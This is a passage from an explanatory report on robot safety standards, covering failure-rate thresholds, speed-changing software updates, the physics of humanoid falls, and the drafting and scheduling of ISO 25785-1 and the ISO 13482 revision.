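A manufacturer can decide in advance which reports will trigger action. Suppose 400 care-home robots each run 5,000 hours a year, or 2 million hours in total. If the protective stop meets PL e, the manufacturer should expect at most 0.2 dangerous failures a year, and the chance of two or more in one year is less than 2%. After a second failure within a year, the manufacturer should assume that its calculation was wrong and take the robots out of service until it finds the cause. It shouldn't wait for an injury, because the two failures may have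 hurt no one only because nobody was nearby.

### When an update makes a different machine

A software update alone can count as a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation, which means the machine must be assessed again. A change counts only if it is unforeseen, adds risk, and requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

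Suppose care homes complain about slow deliveries, and the manufacturer releases an update that raises the robot's top speed from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s. The robot then covers a 40-metre corridor in 27 seconds instead of 40. The table shows which earlier results no longer hold.

| Earlier result | At 1.0 m/s | At 1.5 m/s | What the manufacturer must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy of the robot | 30 J | 67.5 J | Severity estimates; brake endurance test |
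| Stopping distance after the button, braking at 1.25 m/s² | 0.50 m | 1.05 m | Brake design, since the limit is 0.5 m |
| Separation distance, braking at 2.5 m/s² | 1.27 m | 1.89 m | Scanner settings and detection tests |
| Distance at which the monitor must brake for a trolley | 0.35 m | 0.68 m | Monitor settings and fault tests |
| Distance at which the warning signal must start | 3.0 m | 4.5 m | Sound test and flinch trial with residents |
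| Sideways acceleration in a given turn | 1 unit | 2.25 units | Tip-over calculation with the arm out and a full jug |

The simulations and the record of safe hours in service also came from a slower robot, so they are weak evidence about the new one. The inspection for sharp edges and the tests of the barcode lock remain valid. The required performance level does too, because the corridor stop already needed PL e, the highest. The contact measurements on the arm should hold if the arm still moves only when the base is standing still, but COVR's protocol calls for new measurements after any change to the program. The manufacturer should at least repeat the measurements for the worst cases.

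It is less clear whether this update is legally a substantial modification. If the original risk assessment and tests had covered 1.5 m/s, the manufacturer would have foreseen the change, and it would not count. If they had not, and the robot needs a longer-range scanner wired into its safety controls, the update probably does count. But if the existing scanner already detects people 3 m away, and the brakes and stability are adequate, the robot needs no new device. The manufacturer could then argue that the legal definition doesn't apply, even though the risk has probably risen. In any of these cases, an engineer should repeat the tests in the table because the existing results are out of date.

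If the home's technician unlocks the higher speed without the manufacturer's knowledge, the home may legally become the manufacturer, even though it has no test file or engineers. The manufacturer can prevent this by locking the speed limit and keeping it separate from everyday software. It could then update the learned policy every week and use a checksum to confirm that the safety settings had not changed. When it needs to change those settings, it can test a few robots in an empty building and compare their recorded stopping distances with its predictions before using the faster version around residents.

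## Drafting a standard for robots that must balance

When someone presses the care-home robot's stop button, the robot brakes and can then stay upright without power because it stands on wheels. A two-legged robot could climb steps, but it has to keep adjusting its joints to stay up. If a carer cuts its power because it is about to hit a resident, it may fall on the resident instead.

Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) explains that designers must assume a two-legged robot is unstable in whatever pose it freezes. The report comes from a study group at IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. According to the report, committees wrote nearly all robot safety standards for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing. The one exception the group found, the American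 standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, considers only instability caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap for industrial robots. The drafters have no earlier edition to revise, so they have to work out the hazard, the requirements and the tests from scratch.

### How hard a falling robot hits

Suppose the two-legged robot weighs 80 kg and is 1.7 m tall. As a rough model, treat it as a stiff rod with its mass spread evenly along its length, tipping over with its feet fixed to the floor. Its centre of mass starts 0.85 m up, so the fall releases this much energy, where m is the mass, L the height and g the acceleration due to gravity:

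E = m × g × L / 2 = 80 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 670 J

The wheeled care-home robot has 30 J of kinetic energy at full speed. Prather and Keller report that current humanoids average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight, which works out to about 530 J, so the example is somewhat heavy but not extreme.

By the time the rod reaches the floor, all this energy has gone into rotation. A rod turning about one end at a rate ω has energy of ½ × (m × L² / 3) × ω², and its other end moves at ω × L. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed of the head as it lands:

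v = √(3 × g × L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 m/s

This is about ten times the limit calculated earlier for an arm touching a worker's chest. It is also faster than the 5.8 m/s a loose object would reach when dropped from the same height. Because mass cancels out, a lighter robot of the same height hits at the same speed but with less energy.

A falling robot can also hurt someone who is standing. If a child 1.1 m tall stands 1 m from the robot's feet, the rod reaches her head at about 3.2 m/s, having gained about 170 J. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the rod takes about a second to reach 45 degrees and another quarter of a second to reach the floor. A fit worker might step clear in that time, but a resident with a walking frame probably could not.

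Real robots bend at the knees, slip and throw out their arms, so these figures show the size of the hazard but don't predict any particular fall.

### What the standard could require

The simplest requirement is a keep-out distance. Prather and Keller describe one as an illustration, without recommending it. The robot would have a zone around it with a radius equal to its height, and the zone would change shape as the robot moved. If someone entered the zone, the robot would put both feet down, keep almost still and hold a pose so that, if it fell, it would fall away from that person.

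For the example robot the radius would be 1.7 m. That may not be enough, because someone walking at 1.6 m/s can cover 2.0 m during the fall. Adding the two gives 3.7 m, or a circle of 43 m². Some factories have that much room, but the care home's corridor is 1.8 m wide, and a robot that has to stay 3.7 m from people can't hand anyone a cup.

A controlled descent would need less space. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that also weighs 80 kg. The company's founder told Mint that the robot collapses onto itself like an imploding building if it can't recover its balance. Suppose the example robot folds up until its centre of mass is 0.35 m above the floor. Its joints would absorb about 390 J on the way down, leaving about 275 J. If it then toppled like a block 0.7 m tall, its top would hit the floor at 4.5 m/s, within 0.7 m of its feet.

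This works only if the joints still respond, and the robot could trap someone kneeling in front of it. Prather and Keller point out that under most safety standards, stopping a machine must not create new hazards. A balancing robot may have to swing an arm or take another step before it reaches a safe position, so the drafters can't simply copy that rule.

Backup power is comparatively easy to provide. Running the joints at 1,000 W for two seconds takes 2,000 J, which a small battery can supply. But it helps only when the main supply fails, not when the robot slips on a wet floor, is shoved hard or has a software error. It also complicates the emergency stop, because the robot would have to lower itself before cutting power to its joints, while a worker whose hand is caught in its knee needs the joint to release immediately.

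The committee could also limit mass or height. At 40 kg, the robot would release half the energy in a fall, though its head would land just as fast. At 40 kg and 1.2 m, it would release about 235 J and its head would land at about 5.9 m/s. These limits can't fail in use, but the robot would be able to lift and reach less. Some companies have removed the hazard by building robots without legs. Mint describes a robot from Dexmate, a company near San Francisco, with long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. Under the order of risk reduction in ISO 12100, a manufacturer should consider removing a robot's legs before trying to make its falls safer.

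| Requirement | How a tester could check it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-out distance | Trip the robot in several directions and film where its farthest part lands | Handovers and narrow spaces |
| Controlled descent | Disable a joint at different points in the stride and measure the landing | A person right beside the robot |
| Backup power | Disconnect the main battery while the robot walks with a full load | Slips, shoves and software errors |
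| Lower mass or height | Scales and a tape measure | The energy that remains |

Since each of these leaves something out, the drafters will probably have to combine them. One clause might say (the figures are invented) that if main power fails at any point in the stride, at top speed and with a full load, the robot's highest point must be below 0.8 m within one second and no part of it may land more than 0.9 m from its feet. A manufacturer could meet that with a battery, springs or brakes. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group aims to set outcomes of this sort and leave the technical means to manufacturers.

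### Testing a robot's balance

Prather and Keller propose tests for humanoids that pick up and move loads. Testers would push a standing robot and record the largest force it withstands, walk it over slopes and uneven ground, load it until its balance suffers, and have it hand objects to a person. In the fall test, they would knock the robot over, measure the impact, and check whether it ends up in a safe position.

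The fall test is expensive to do properly. A tester needs about 300 descents without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 goes wrong, and each descent may damage the robot. The study group also admits that nobody has proved a robot passing a fixed set of tests will do as well at real work, and there are far more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone could test.

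The usual grading of safety functions doesn't fit well either. A performance level limits dangerous failures per hour, but a robot can fall while every part is working, because somebody bumped it or the floor was uneven. If a robot takes 2,000 steps an hour, one fall in a million hours is one in two billion steps, which no test could confirm. Prather and Keller suggest measuring how often the robot keeps its balance in stated conditions, and borrowing methods from self-driving car engineers, who already analyse harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough.

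The robot could also monitor its own balance. One established measure is the *capture point*, the place where it must put its foot to come to rest in a single step. In a simple model with the centre of mass at a constant height h, that point lies ahead of the centre of mass by:

d = v × √(h / g)

For the example robot at 1.0 m/s, d is 0.29 m. If a shove raises its speed to 2.0 m/s, d becomes 0.59 m, and a robot whose leg can't reach that far needs more than one step to recover, or falls. A standard could require the robot to slow down whenever the capture point gets close to the limit of the leg's reach. Prather and Keller warn that such conditions establish whether a robot can still avoid a fall, but don't truly measure how stable it is.

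### From proposal to publication

A new ISO standard starts as a proposal. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, from BSI, the British member of ISO, sets out the case that national bodies considered for a standard on balancing robots. The case was that companies were already using these robots at their sites and expected to use more, while the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industry. BSI gave the public a form for commenting on the proposal.

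After approval, a working group of experts writes the text. This group's meetings last several days, according to Novanta, and smaller groups redraft disputed passages in between. By early 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul, ZDNet Korea reports, citing Carole Franklin, who directs standards at A3, the American automation trade association.

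The text next goes to the committee's members as a committee draft, and they comment until they reach consensus. Then the national bodies vote on a Draft International Standard. According to ISO (2026), at least 75% of the bodies that cast a vote must approve it, and the same threshold applies to the final draft. If 20 countries vote, at least 15 must approve. The second draft of ISO 12100 failed the vote on the Draft International Standard.

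The table sets the new project beside the revision of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, as both stood in June 2026.

| Stage | What happens | ISO 25785-1 | ISO 13482 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies decide whether to start | Approved May 2025 | Work began November 2021 |
| Working draft | Experts write the text | Three meetings by early 2026 | Completed |
| Committee draft | Members comment and seek consensus | Consultation under way | Comments closed September 2023 |
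| Draft International Standard | 12-week vote, 75% needed | Still to come | Vote ended November 2024 |
| Final draft | 8-week vote, 75% needed | Still to come | Registered July 2025, vote not started |
| Publication | ISO puts the standard on sale | Planned for about May 2028 | Still to come |

According to ISO, consultation on the committee draft of ISO 25785-1 started in June, 13 months after the project's approval. Franklin calls the 36-month schedule fast for a standard.

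The record of ISO 13482 suggests that the schedule for ISO 25785-1 may be too fast. *Robotics*, a page by the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the ISO 13482 revision to 15 November 2021. Genorma dates the end of the committee comments to 6 September 2023, and ISS, the Serbian standards body, dates the registration of the final draft to 24 July 2025, almost 23 months later. If ISO 25785-1 needs as long after a consultation that ends in August 2026, its final draft will be ready in July 2028, two months after the planned publication. Almost 11 months after ISO registered the final draft of ISO 13482, it was still waiting for a vote, and the publication date of 22 March 2026 listed in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* had passed.

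The new edition of the industrial robot standard took even longer, nearly eight years according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Its drafters had to add collaborative applications, cybersecurity and guidance from separate technical reports, and factories used the 2011 edition in the meantime. The group drafting ISO 25785-1 has a narrower subject but no earlier text to rely on when its members disagree.

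### Why balance sets the scope

The new standard covers industrial mobile robots with *actively controlled stability*. ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs, wheels and arms. Franklin told a conference in South Korea that people in the industry found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is because designs differ so much in their limbs and wheels.

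The choice also makes engineering sense, because the hazard comes from the need to balance. A robot dog or a machine that balances on two wheels can topple when its power fails, though neither looks human, whereas a robot with a head and two arms stays up if it has a broad wheeled base. If the definition had been based on appearance, the committee would have had to decide whether a robot without a head counted, and manufacturers could have avoided the standard by changing a robot's shell. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* similarly argues for classifying humanoids by what they can do, where people use them and what risks they pose. ISO has a sister project, ISO 26058-1, for industrial mobile robots that don't have to balance.

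The scope is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Franklin says the group drew this boundary carefully to avoid overlapping with other standards, and ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots used elsewhere. The limit also makes the standard easier to draft, because an employer can train workers to keep away from a robot that is losing its balance.

As a result, the standard would not have applied to the shows where humanoids struck children this year. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, so it may not have applied to the humanoid that kicked its operator in September. A care home that bought the two-legged rival would have to look to ISO 13482. Under the 2014 edition, as Prather and Keller describe it, manufacturers are to minimise instability, but the stability tests it refers them to are for wheelchairs.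 The draft revision has clauses on stability control and on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision.

Even factories will get only part of what they need in 2028, because ISO 25785-1 covers only the robot itself. ISO will develop a separate second part on integrating these robots into working applications, which heavily affects the keep-out distance at a particular site. Until that part is published, the safest course is to separate the robots from people completely. Mint reports that robots made by the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

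### Faster work outside ISO

China is moving faster, and its standards cover more topics. At the end of February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a national system of standards for humanoid robots and the AI that drives them. According to 24 Chasa, the system has six parts, from basic common standards to safety and ethics, and more than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users took part. In August the ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies putting them into practice. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) gives the public comment period as 25 August to 23 September.

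The hundred standards in the Chinese plan include ones for terminology, interfaces, identification codes and ways of grading what robots can do, as well as safety. Together they are less than a hundred times the work of ISO 25785-1, because a standard for the shape of a connector is much easier to agree on than one for how an 80 kg machine should fall. The target is also a number of documents, so the committees could reach it without settling the hardest safety questions.

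China has good reason to set standards quickly. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the country made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and expects to pass 100,000 for the full year. China's industry ministry has proposed a national ethics standard that would be mandatory, unlike ISO standards. Humanoids would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they were switched on and let users turn off their emotional mode with one touch. For a resident who may mistake a robot for a friend, those rules would matter more than most of what ISO 25785-1 covers.

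The IEEE study group looked for gaps that standards bodies should fill, rather than writing a standard itself. More than 60 people worked on this for over a year, led by Aaron Prather of ASTM International, another standards organisation. Their report concentrates on classification, stability and how people and robots interact. The group recommends that ASTM develop test methods, IEEE develop performance measures and ISO set the safety thresholds, so that their rules don't conflict.

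This division is sensible, but it makes each body depend on the others. For example, ISO can't set a meaningful pass mark for a fall test until ASTM has written the test. Oitzman (2025) reports in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that Prather expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would mean some time between spring 2027 and autumn 2028.

### Slowness, companies and prices

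The most common complaint about standards committees is that technology overtakes them. At the 2026 production rate given by Global Times, Chinese factories alone could make well over 100,000 more humanoids before ISO 25785-1 is published. Until then, as Prather and Keller put it, each manufacturer carries the whole burden of proving that its robot is safe enough, and customers have no common test for comparing the results.

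Franklin answers that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and that companies should plan for the coming requirements while designing their robots. Oitzman sees a benefit in the wait, which may reduce the pressure to rush humanoids to market. He also thinks companies can't safely put humanoids to work alongside people until the standards exist. That seems too strong, since a manufacturer can make its own safety case, though without standards it would have little to compare that case with.

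Publishing early is also risky. If the committee had required only backup power in 2025, a manufacturer could have complied with a robot that fell on wet floors. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the test methods first and add limits once laboratories have tested enough robots. Prather and Keller recommend a similar approach, with tests and measures as the basis for later safety thresholds.

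Company influence is harder to dismiss. Novanta says that taking part gives it "early visibility into emerging market expectations" and a chance to help shape the standards. Roberta Nelson Shea, the convenor of the group that revised ISO 10218, works for Universal Robots, which makes the light arms that the new edition covers. Companies have an interest in requirements that their products already meet. China's programme has the same problem. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that the manufacturers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped to draft the ethics rules.

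In defence of the committees, few people outside these companies have watched hundreds of humanoids fall. Franklin stresses that ISO works by openness and consensus, and each country has one vote in the decisive ballots. These protections work best against a single company seeking an advantage, and less well when all the manufacturers want the same thing, such as freedom from detailed requirements. Novanta describes avoiding overly prescriptive rules as one of the group's central challenges. An outcome-based rule such as "the robot shall fall safely" can be just as strict as a prescriptive one if the committee attaches a test and a number to it, but without them it would be little better than the First Law as a specification.

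People also have to pay to read the finished standard. ISO (2025) charges 227 Swiss francs for the second part of ISO 10218. A robot manufacturer can easily afford this, but the price is enough to stop a resident's daughter from checking what a certificate means. Standards bodies depend partly on sales, so they would need other funding to offer free access. The case for public funding is strongest where a government gives a standard legal effect, because people should be able to read the rules that a court may use.

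### Does the home-robot draft lack limits and tests?

In May 2026, IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* made the more specific criticism that the revision of ISO 13482 sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no enforcement mechanisms that might deal with the complexities of people and robots working together. The magazine interviewed Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.

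Lee argues that safety depends on how the person and the robot respond to each other, so a committee can't ensure it by limiting the robot's outputs. Suppose the care-home robot stops to let a resident through a doorway, but she waits for it. The robot detects that she has stopped and sets off just as she steps forward, although neither action is unsafe by itself.

The draft that ISO (2024) put to the vote doesn't support the broadest reading of the criticism. It has clauses headed "verification and validation" for most of the hazards it covers, including autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. A normative annex of about 17 pages sets performance requirements for safety functions, and other clauses deal with speed and force control. Another annex, which is only informative, gives an example of a method for testing braking distance. Enforcement is a job for regulators and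 courts, whatever the standard.

Lee's own claim is narrower and more convincing. He says the standard does not set binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the relationship between person and robot. A clause on verification might call for a trial with residents or only an inspection of the design, and no annex in the draft is devoted to testing an encounter like the one in the doorway. The committee could add such a test without solving the whole problem. Testers could stage the encounter with residents who use walking frames, count how often both parties move at once, and set a maximum.

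Lee also asks whose way of walking sets the baseline, and says that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. ISO counts consumers among the interests on its committees, but a consumer representative may be a fit forty-year-old. This affects numbers such as the assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, which someone who walked with a frame would probably have questioned.

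A footnote in ISO 13482 to the standards on approach speeds and body dimensions requires anyone who uses the figures to consider whether they suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". If they don't, the manufacturer has to find better ones. A committee that included older people might have asked for those measurements before the vote.
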